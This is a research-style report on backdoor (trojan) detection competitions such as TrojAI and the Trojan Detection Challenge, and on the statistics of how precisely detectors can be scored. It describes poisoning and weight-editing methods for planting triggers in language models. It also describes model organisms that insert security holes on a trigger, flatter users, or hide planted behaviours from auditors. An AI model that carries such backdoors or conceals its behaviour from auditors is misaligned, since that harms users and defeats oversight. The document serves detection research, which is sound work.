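# Large populations of trojaned models in backdoor-detection competitions: what their precise estimates show, and whether small models can stand in for frontier ones

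## Trojaned models, detectors and the shortage of large test cases

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On any other input the model works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan. Trojan detection means determining whether a finished model contains a trojan. Starting in 2020, two series of public competitions, the US government's TrojAI program and the Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, trained thousands of neural networks to measure how well anyone can do this. Most of those networks are small. Researchers who look for hidden flaws in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have had far fewer flawed models to practise on.

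### Trojans and triggers

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, an early web page from IARPA, the agency behind the program, gives the example of a network being trained to read traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs, each with a yellow square on it and labelled as a speed limit sign. The network learns to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong. But if the network is used in a self-driving car, anyone can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

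A trojan in a text model works the same way, with words in place of the yellow square. One of TrojAI's triggers was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes how the testers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further on chosen examples) to give one particular response when the prompt contained such a phrase. A user who never typed the phrase would have no reason to suspect a trojan.

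The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will discover the trojan when it activates by accident. Text triggers require a compromise, as Reese and colleagues found when they chose their phrases. A person reading the input may notice an odd string of words, but a common idiom that attracts no attention is more likely to set off the trojan by accident. The attacker can sometimes use something already in the scene as the trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the agency's current program page, describes a network that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

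Triggers also vary in how reliably they work. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which a trojaned model shows the planted behaviour. If a tester puts yellow squares on 1,000 pictures of stop signs and the network classifies 970 of them as speed limit signs, the ASR is 97%.

In practice, trojans can be hard to distinguish from ordinary flaws. A network that keeps misclassifying one class of image may contain a trojan or may have been badly trained. Networks without trojans also have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an already trained network err. A small patch that reliably changes a network's answer could therefore indicate either a trojan or a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe such false alarms as a major problem throughout TrojAI. The testers tried to limit them by training networks that were accurate and fairly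 robust to adversarial attack, but they concede that the problem never went away.

### Scoring a detector

A detector is a procedure that takes a model and returns a score or probability that the model is trojaned. To test a detector, testers need models they already know to be trojaned or clean. Nobody knows this about a model downloaded from the internet, so testers train their own, some with trojans and others in the same way but without them. The clean models are needed because, in a test with only trojaned models, a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

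In a hypothetical test, a detector scores 200 models, half of them trojaned, and the tester flags every model with a score above 0.5.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean models | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of trojaned models that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of clean models that it passes, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Each figure comes from one row of the table, so neither depends on how many trojaned models the tester chose to include. This is useful because an even split suits a test but almost certainly does not match the proportion of trojaned models in the world. The share of flagged models that are trojaned does depend on the split. In the table, it is 80 out of 90. If the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scanned 10,000 downloaded models of which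 only 100 held a trojan, it would flag 80 of those and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 7% of the flagged models would be trojaned.

Both figures depend on the threshold. A tester who flags everything above 0.3 instead of 0.5 will usually catch more trojans and raise more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked trojaned model scores above a randomly picked clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

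AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every trojaned model 0.51 and every clean model 0.50 would have an AUC of 1, but it would be of little use to someone who did not already know where to set the threshold.

### TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge

Kiran Karra, an engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, which helped test the TrojAI detectors, pointed out that the best systems are so expensive to train that users often buy them pretrained, and that even those who train their own usually take some of the data from elsewhere. Either practice gives an attacker a chance to insert a trojan. TrojAI therefore took the position of a buyer, who can inspect the finished model but knows little or nothing about the data and training that produced it.

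IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It asked industry for comments on the idea in December 2018, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018), presented the program to prospective contractors in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. A second phase, from 2022, added more kinds of model and the task of removing trojans, and the final report is dated 23 January 2026. Four lead contractors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) built detectors with their university partners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the tests. The program ran in rounds, each a contest with its own task, architectures, trojan types and test models. The rounds started with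 image classification in June 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. In a detection round, NIST released some models for practice and kept the test models to itself. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on machines without internet access, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Outsiders could enter too. No contractor ever handled the test models, so the scores reflect what the software did without anyone studying those models by hand.

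The Trojan Detection Challenge was an academic contest meant to find out whether trojans are easy to detect, or had only looked easy because few attackers had tried to hide them from detectors. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe its first edition in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. The detection track ran from 19 July to 5 November 2022, according to the leaderboard site, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). Participants received image-classifying networks labelled as trojaned or clean, built a detector from them, and then scored a further set whose labels the organisers withheld. The organisers measured detection performance by AUC. To test whether detection was still easy when trojans were hidden, they trained their trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. They also opened a track in which participants built trojans meant to escape detection, and in a final round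 they tested the detectors on trojans made with one of the best methods from that track.

The 2023 edition kept the name but moved to language models and set a different task. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) lists a trojan track and a track on coaxing a model into forbidden behaviour. The trojan track ran from July to November, and CodaLab (2023) describes a single language model holding 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Participants knew the target texts and had to recover the triggers. Because there was only one model and participants did not have to tell trojaned models from clean ones, the contest yields no estimate of anyone's sensitivity or specificity.

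### Model organisms, and why there are few large ones

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding it. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares this to biologists giving mice a disease in order to study it. The practice has spread among researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out the program. It argues that nobody can tell whether a technique catches deception without a case in which the deception is certainly there. It also acknowledges that the more heavily researchers steer a model into misbehaving, the less they can learn from its misbehaviour about how likely such a flaw is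 to arise by itself.

Trojaned networks rest on the same logic, and the two lines of work overlap. The well-known model organisms in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) are language models with trojans. They write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. Other organisms have no trigger in the TrojAI sense. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026) describes language models with a range of planted behaviours. Flattery of the user can appear in almost any conversation, while a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests appears only in discussions of policy. One model gives uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

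Sheshadri and colleagues built their collection because earlier work had supplied "only a handful" of problematic models for testing audits, which look for this kind of hidden behaviour. One reason for the shortage is that making a large organism requires a large model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) researchers can change, and the developers of the strongest models mostly keep those weights to themselves. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. Of the more than 19,000 models in TrojAI's datasets, fewer than 200 are large language models, and none has over 9 billion parameters.

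Planting the flaw also takes a lot of work. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters that is well short of the current frontier. For each of 14 behaviours they generated 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and, for a second training method, 40,000 documents describing it. The resulting models often disclosed the planted behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a system that hides something, so the team trained them again to resist such questions. Testing takes a lot of work too. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

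The researchers also have to show that the flaw is present. For a trojaned sign-reader, they can apply the yellow square to some pictures and calculate the ASR. A faint political bias can't be measured as directly. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios written to bring out its behaviour, had another language model grade the responses, and compared the resulting rate with that of unaltered Llama. Even this may not be enough, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends validating organisms on further criteria that serve as proxies for realism, while warning that a trainer could end up optimising for the proxies.

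AuditBench contains 56 models, which is a large collection for the field. However, each of its 14 behaviours appears in four versions that differ only in how the team trained them, so for many purposes the collection is closer to 14 cases than to 56. All 56 models also derive from the same Llama model, so they can't show how results vary from one base model to another.

Test cases are therefore plentiful for small models and scarce for large ones, which raises two questions. The first is what thousands of small trojaned models establish about a detector. A large sample can give a precise estimate of the detector's score for the population behind it, meaning all the models that one recipe can produce, but a real attacker can use another recipe. The second is whether small models can replace the missing large ones. They could if a detector's score on small networks predicted its score on large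 ones, or if the ranking of detectors at least stayed the same. Differences in the hidden behaviour could prevent this, as could differences in size. A method that is good at finding yellow squares that change a label may fail to detect a chatbot's slight preference for one country's interests.

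## How the competitions built their populations of models

TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, for 27 datasets. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* has an entry for each of the 27 and for an earlier "round0". The details changed from round to round, but the steps stayed much the same. The testers chose a task and one or more architectures, drew the settings for each model, and planted trojans in about half of the models, usually by tampering with their training data. After training, they kept only the models that worked well enough and split these into a practice set and one or two test sets. Each step narrows the population to which a detector's score applies.

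### Choosing a task and drawing the settings

The rounds cover classifying images, finding objects in images, processing text, steering an agent through a simulated world, cyber-security tasks such as spotting malware, and, from 2024, generating text with large language models. Reese and colleagues explain that the testers used architectures of the usual kind and size for each task. Some of the malware detectors and simulated agents therefore have only a few small layers, while the language models have billions of parameters.

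The image rounds came first. The testers made artificial pictures by pasting invented traffic signs onto road scenes, and trained each network to tell the signs apart. They varied the networks within a round through a designed experiment, in which they listed the factors that might make a trojan harder to detect, gave each factor a few levels, and spread the models over the combinations. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* lists the factors for the first round, including the architecture (ResNet50, Inception v3 or DenseNet-121, all standard image networks) and the size of the trigger, which covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign. The testers let the size vary by about four percentage points around each level.

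Later rounds added more factors. For the December 2020 round, the testers used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists two algorithms for this, three strengths of alteration, two shares of the training batches to alter (10% or 30%) and, for one of the algorithms, four settings for the number of steps. That makes 30 versions of the adversarial training, not counting the choices of architecture and trigger.

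Reese and colleagues estimate that by February 2021 the settings under the testers' control allowed about 900 million models in a single image round. They had around 300 to analyse, or 0.00003% of the possible models. A random sample of 300 can still give a good estimate of detectors' average performance across all the possible models, but it can't show how they perform at each combination of settings. Some features of that round also varied without anyone controlling them, including the chance of simulated fog or rain in the pictures. So many models had a low chance of fog or rain that the analysts could not tell whether the weather affected detection.

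In the December 2020 round, NIST drew the practice models and the test models from the same "generating distribution", which is what this report means by a population. This makes the statistics straightforward, because the test models are a new sample from the population the teams practised on. But it also makes the test easier for the detectors, because no test model was built in an unfamiliar way.

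### Planting the trojans

For image trojans, the testers altered and relabelled training pictures as in the stop-sign example, usually with a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. One network could hold up to four triggers. Many triggers worked on only one class of sign. To teach the network this restriction, the testers often pasted the same polygon onto other signs and left those labels correct. Some triggers worked only in a particular place or colour. Others were Instagram-style filters that changed the colour of the whole picture, which broke a common assumption among detection methods that a trigger is a compact patch.

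The testers could plant more kinds of misbehaviour in networks that find objects. A trigger could make the network miss an object, draw its outline in the wrong place, give it the wrong name or report an object that was not there. In one example from Reese and colleagues, the network misses a zebra with a patch on it but still finds all the other zebras.

The first language-model round used fixed phrases to trigger fixed responses, which proved too easy to detect. Fine-tuning had repeated "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often that the models completed the phrase as soon as anyone typed "mercury". The testers then replaced the fixed response with a kind of behaviour. When the prompt contained the trigger, a model would answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it. The trojaned models wrote advertisements that had not been in their training data, so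 they had not merely memorised strings.

Agents that learn by trial and error have no labels to change, so the testers changed the rewards. In the LavaWorld rounds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square while avoiding squares of lava. When the trigger was present, the testers rewarded the agent for entering the lava. One version used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger, a pattern that could occur by chance in the ordinary simulation. The testers considered this more realistic than a trigger that alters the signal between an agent's sensors and its network, which an attacker can rarely do.

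The cyber-security rounds also left the labels unchanged. To plant a trojan in a network that sorts PDF files into malicious and harmless, the testers worked out which features of a file mattered most to a clean network. They set between 3 and 30 of these features to very common or very rare values in some of the harmless files, then trained a new network on the result. The network learned to associate that pattern with harmless files, which could help an attacker get malware past it. The testers kept only the altered files that could exist as valid PDFs.

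All of these recipes change the data or rewards a model receives during training. An attacker with a finished model can instead edit its weights directly. Reese and colleagues cite BadEdit, a method that planted trojans in language models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an ASR near 100%.

### Training from scratch or from a shared source

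A tester can plant a trojan either while training a network from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one. TrojAI's testers trained from scratch whenever they could.

Their main reason was variety. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with very different weights, even if they do the same job equally well. A detector that uses weight analysis (looking for a trojan in the statistics of a model's parameters, without running the model) has to distinguish the trojan's traces from these other differences. Fine-tuned models are much more alike, because they start from the same weights and do not move far from them. If the source model is public, a detector can subtract its weights and examine what remains. According to Reese and colleagues, this makes the problem significantly easier for weight analysis. They report that trigger inversion, which searches for an input change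 that would act as a trigger, instead worked better on models trained from scratch.

Reese and colleagues estimate that training one of the simpler models, such as an image classifier, from scratch takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The December 2020 round contains 1,584 networks. At that rate, a single A100 would need between 330 and 660 days to train them all. A government laboratory can spread this work over many processors, but it can't afford to train even a modest language model from scratch dozens of times. The object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public pretrained models, and every large-language-model round did the same.

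NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes the first of these language-model rounds. Every model in that round started as Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The testers retrained all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA on the other half. LoRA requires less computation, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Half of the models held a trojan. Participants could download clean models and the source model from the public site Hugging Face.

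Reese and colleagues argue that training from scratch is more realistic as well as harder. Its realism is debatable, because in one of the attacks they had in mind, an attacker downloads a model from a public site, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. Fine-tuned models test that attack better, and a defender may well have the original for comparison. Models trained from scratch suit the case where a buyer has only the finished network.

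The choice also makes it harder to compare small and large models. TrojAI's language models are far larger than its early image networks and, unlike them, share a source. If a method does better or worse on the language models, size may not be the cause.

### Which models entered the datasets

Training sometimes produces a network that is inaccurate, or one that learns its ordinary task but not the trojan, so the testers set minimum standards for each round. In the December 2020 round, networks had to classify more than 99% of images correctly. In a question-answering round from August 2023, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions with the trigger. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a model's answer matches the expected one, which was the attacker's chosen answer when the question contained the trigger.

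The standard was stricter in llm-pretrain-apr2024. A trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with a score of about 0.25 for guessing), and each of its triggers had to have an ASR above 95%. The testers trained 209 models for this round, and the final dataset has 24. The 209 differed in the learning rate (four values), the share of poisoned examples (1% or 2%), the batch size (two values), the number of passes through the data (five values), whether LoRA was used, and whether the planted response came directly after the trigger or anywhere later in the text. These settings allow 320 combinations, before any choice of phrases, but the round has only 12 test models.

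Across ten of the rounds, the testers had 28,235 models left over, more than they put into all 27 datasets. Some of these missed the standards for accuracy or ASR, but others were spares. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* series includes them as a separate collection, with a warning about their quality. More than half, 15,464, come from one round of small text classifiers, where the testers planted trojans in bulk and didn't need most of the resulting models. The count includes no large language models, so it leaves out the unused models from llm-pretrain-apr2024. Altogether, the testers trained more than 47,000 models.

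The standards exclude trojans that work only some of the time. Such a trojan might be enough for an attacker, for instance if many people use the model or the attacker can keep trying. Most trojans in the competition populations work reliably, and a detector's score on them may not carry over to less reliable ones.

### Dividing the models, and the price of size

The testers divided the models that passed into a public training set, a withheld test set and, in most rounds, a second withheld set called the holdout set. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so a team might gradually tune its detector to the particular models in the test set. The testers used the holdout set to check for this.

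Of the 19,264 models, 8,770 were for training, 5,466 for testing and 5,028 for the holdout sets. The table compares ten of the rounds. Its counts and total sizes come from Reese and colleagues, and the last column is the total size divided by the number of models.

| Round | Training | Test | Holdout | All models | Total size (GB) | Average size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| image-classification-jun2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 123.5 | 103 |
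| image-classification-dec2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 1,584 | 289.6 | 183 |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 2,664 | 35.2 | 13 |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-apr2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 | 1,008 | 18.9 | 19 |
| cyber-pdf-dec2022 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| object-detection-feb2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 | 486 | 143.4 | 295 |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | 238 | 238 | 238 | 714 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
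| nlp-question-answering-aug2023 | 120 | 240 | none | 360 | 206.0 | 572 |
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | 12 | 12 | none | 24 | 304.7 | 12,694 |
| llm-instruct-oct2024 | 11 | 136 | none | 147 | 317.7 | 2,161 |
| All 27 datasets | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 19,264 | 3,258.6 | 169 |

The sources disagree on the size of some training sets. For llm-pretrain-apr2024, NIST lists two training models, both trojaned, while Reese and colleagues count 12. For the image round of February 2021, the entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* series lists 1,008 training models, while Reese and colleagues count 1,007. These differences hardly affect the total, and both sources list 12 test models for llm-pretrain-apr2024.

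The early image rounds each gave teams about 1,000 labelled models. Later the testers cut the training sets, in some rounds to a single clean model and a single trojaned one, because they wanted detectors that could work from little data. In the two rounds of sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, the training set fell from 1,656 models in March 2021 to 48 in April. This made the task harder for the teams, but the test set stayed roughly the same size, so the testers could still measure the detectors about as precisely.

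TrojAI's three large-language-model datasets, one of which was for removing trojans rather than detecting them, contain only 194 models. These are 1% of TrojAI's models but take up 815 of its 3,259 gigabytes, or 25% of the storage. They average 4.2 gigabytes each, about 33 times the average for all the other models. The 24 models in llm-pretrain-apr2024 take up as much space as about 23,000 of the March 2021 sentiment classifiers. The testers made no holdout sets for the language models, so they had no separate group of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

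The llm-instruct-oct2024 round had 136 test models, closer to the number in the image rounds (at most 288 each) than in the language-model round six months earlier. Its models take up only about 2.2 gigabytes each, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Many of them are therefore probably smaller models, or LoRA adapters stored without their base models, which would explain how the testers could make so many.

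### The Trojan Detection Challenge and the SaTML contests

Mazeika and colleagues trained more than 6,000 networks for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. To limit the computation, they used small networks and four standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of animals and objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST, Wide ResNets for the two CIFAR collections, and a small vision transformer for GTSRB. TrojAI's testers, by contrast, varied the architecture within a single image round.

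The Challenge had tracks for detecting trojans, building trojans that escape detection, and analysing trojans. Every network in the analysis track was trojaned, and participants had to identify the class that the trigger produced or reconstruct the trigger. For detection and analysis, the organisers scored participants on a validation set during the contest and on a separate test set at the end.

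Running this kind of contest with language models would have required thousands of large models. To avoid that expense, the 2023 edition planted many trojans in each of a few models. However, trojans that share a model and a training run provide less evidence about a method than the same number in separate models would.

SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two contests in 2024 that also used very few models. *Competition Report* (2024) covers the one on language models. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2 7B to be harmless chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. They poisoned this training so that each copy would comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained its own secret trigger. Participants had to find the triggers. The organisers poisoned 25% of the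 data to ensure that the trojans were strong, compared with the 1% or 2% that TrojAI's testers used in llm-pretrain-apr2024.

The contest's training, validation and test sets were made up of prompts rather than models. The organisers released 42,000 prompts for training and 500 for validation, and kept 2,300 private for the final ranking. With 2,300 prompts, they could measure very precisely how well a proposed trigger worked on one of the five models, but they could learn much less about whether the same search method would succeed on a sixth model. All five models were trojaned, so the contest could not measure false alarms on clean ones.

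The other SaTML contest, which Reese and colleagues describe because a TrojAI team entered it, used just one network. The organisers fine-tuned 16 trojans into a ResNet-50 that could already classify photographs. They told contestants about 12 and kept four secret. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, and four were textures over the whole image, such as wood grain or a jaguar's coat. The other eight, including the four secret ones, were ordinary objects in the picture, such as a fork or a potted plant. Contestants aimed to reconstruct the triggers in a form that people could recognise, so the organisers showed the results to 100 survey participants, who tried to pick the right trigger from eight options.

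These 16 trojans differ greatly in strength. The patches have an ASR of 92% to 98%, the textures 82% to 100%, and the ordinary objects only 18% to 43%. Requiring an ASR above 95%, as TrojAI's testers did in llm-pretrain-apr2024, would have excluded 11 of the 16, including all four secret trojans.

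## How the number of models sets the precision of a detector's score

TrojAI's December 2020 image round had 288 test models, and its first language-model round had 12. If half of each set held a trojan, there would be 144 trojaned models in the image round and six in the language-model round. A detector that found 130 of the 144 and all six would have a sensitivity of 90% on the image networks and 100% on the language models. But a detector that misses nearly half of all trojans in such language models could plausibly also find all six.

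The six trojaned models are a sample used to estimate the detector's true sensitivity, which is the share of all trojaned models in the population that it would flag. A 95% confidence interval is a range for that share, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

### Intervals for sensitivity and specificity

The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of trojaned models. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, and 1.96 standard errors either way cover 95% of a bell curve. The method fails when n is small or p is close to 1. If a detector finds six trojans out of six, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using such intervals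 when a test of language models has fewer than a few hundred data points. They found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the results, also perform poorly on small samples, and that better-suited methods are easy to use.

One of the better methods is the Wilson interval. It keeps every possible true sensitivity s for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from s instead of from the observed share. Solving for s gives the two ends of the interval:

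(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The terms in z²/n pull the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. Their effect is large when n is 6 and very small when n is 144.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. It excludes any sensitivity at which the detector would have had less than a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did, or less than a 2.5% chance of doing at least as poorly. When a detector finds six trojans out of six, the lower end of the interval is the sensitivity s for which s⁶ = 0.025, which is 54%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 50% would find all six only 1.6% of the time, so the interval excludes 50%.

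The table applies both methods to four sample sizes. The row with 50 trojaned models corresponds to TrojAI's first image round, which had 100 test models. The last column gives the standard error of an AUC of 0.90 when the test has equal numbers of clean and trojaned models.

| Trojans found | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval | Standard error of an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 144 | 84.3% to 94.1% | 84.2% to 94.6% | 0.019 |
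| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% | 0.032 |
| 6 of 6 | 61.0% to 100% | 54.1% to 100% | 0.098 |
| 3 of 3 | 43.8% to 100% | 29.2% to 100% | 0.146 |

The choice between the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals hardly matters with 144 trojaned models, but with three it moves the lower end of the interval by 15 percentage points. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, and is usually wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval contains the true value close to 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular values. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the cautious choice for a claim about safety, and by that method a perfect score on three models is still consistent with a detector that misses 70% of trojans.

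Both methods also work for specificity, with clean models in place of trojaned ones. The width of the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of models, so halving the ten-point interval from 144 trojaned models takes about 576 of them.

### The standard error of an AUC

AUC compares each trojaned model with each clean one, so a test with 144 of each yields 20,736 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each model takes part in 144 of them, and a single clean model with an unusually high score makes many of them come out wrong. The standard error of an AUC of 0.90 is therefore larger than the 0.002 that independent comparisons would give.

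Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed radiologists how to allow for this. With A for the AUC, T for the number of trojaned models and C for the number of clean ones, the standard error is:

√{ [A(1 − A) + (T − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (T × C) }

The term A(1 − A) is the variance of a single comparison. Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen trojaned models both score above the same clean model. If the two comparisons were independent, that chance would be A², so Q₁ − A² is the covariance between comparisons that share a clean model. Q₂ is the chance that one trojaned model scores above two randomly chosen clean models, and Q₂ − A² is the covariance between comparisons that share a trojaned model.

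A tester can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ from the detector's scores. To plan a test before any scores exist, Hanley and McNeil used the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These are exact if the scores follow negative exponential distributions, and they found that other plausible distributions gave nearly the same standard error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the approximations with DeLong's method, which uses the full set of scores, on 40 datasets. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on the datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

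For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 144 models in each class, the numerator is 0.09 + 143 × 0.0082 + 143 × 0.0426, or about 7.36. Dividing by 20,736 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.019, nine times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. With six models in each class, the standard error is 0.098.

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.86 to 0.94 for the larger test and from 0.71 to 1.09 for the smaller one, although no AUC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn against symmetric intervals in such cases. Their rule of thumb is to find the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error, and to use a symmetric interval only if at least five of those pairs would be in the wrong order. The larger test is equivalent to about 254 independent pairs, with 25 in the wrong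 order, and the smaller one to about nine, with one in the wrong order.

One remedy is to calculate the interval for the logarithm of A/(1 − A), which has no upper limit, and then convert its ends back to AUCs. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, which pools AUCs from many medical studies, uses this scale. This method gives intervals of 0.86 to 0.93 for the larger test and 0.52 to 0.99 for the smaller one, so an observed AUC of 0.90 on 12 models is compatible with both a detector that barely beats guessing and one that is almost perfect.

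Neither calculation works if the detector ranks all six trojaned models above all six clean ones. The AUC is then 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, the same false certainty as the textbook interval for sensitivity. A detector that guessed would produce this perfect ranking once in 924 tries, so twelve models can be enough to show that a detector beats guessing, though not to measure how good it is. With three models in each class, a guesser would produce a perfect ranking once in 20 tries.

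Comparing two detectors takes more models than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases (here, models) give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 takes 176 cases of each class for each method, and telling 0.90 from 0.925 takes 960. These numbers apply when each method has its own test cases. TrojAI ran its detectors on the same models, which removes some of the chance variation, so it could use fewer. Even so, small gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard of 100 or 288 models may well be due to chance.

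### Bounding the false-alarm rate

Some claims are out of reach without a large number of clean models. Suppose that someone wants to use a detector only if its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity, is below 1%. The best possible test result is no false alarms at all. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in n clean models would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester therefore needs 299 clean models without a single false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. One false alarm raises the requirement to 473. (These bounds are one-sided, because nobody minds if the false-alarm rate is lower than expected.)

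No TrojAI test set was large enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1%. The largest, for the March 2021 sentiment classifiers, had 504 models, about 252 of them clean. If a detector raised no false alarms on those, the result would show only that its rate is below 1.2%. The same result would give an upper limit of about 2% with the 144 clean models of the December 2020 round, and 39% with six clean language models.

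Even 299 clean models would often be too few, because a good detector can fail the test by bad luck. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through all 299 without a false alarm only 22% of the time. The tester must also fix the threshold before looking at these models. Anyone who picks it afterwards can set it just above the highest clean score and get a perfect result from almost any detector.

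Adding trojaned models does not tighten this bound. Clean models are often easier to make, since nobody has to plant a trojan and check that it works, but half of each competition's test models were trojaned. That split suits AUC, which needs both classes. A tester who mainly wanted to bound the false-alarm rate would do better with many more clean models.

### From a half-trojaned test set to real use

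When trojans are rare, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. If half the models in a test set are trojaned, a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is correct for 90% of the models it flags. Now suppose it scans 100,000 downloaded models, of which one in 1,000 has a trojan. It flags 90 of the 100 trojaned models and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones, so under 1% of its alarms are true.

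The general formula for the share of alarms that are true, which medical statisticians call the positive predictive value, is:

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Prevalence is the share of models that hold a trojan. Nobody knows it for the models on public sites, so one in 1,000 is an assumption. At any low prevalence, though, most alarms are false. In this example, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% raises the share of alarms that are true from 0.9% to only 1.0%. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% instead raises that share to 8.3%.

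For half of the alarms to be true at this prevalence, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, which is about 13 times the number of clean models in TrojAI's largest test set.

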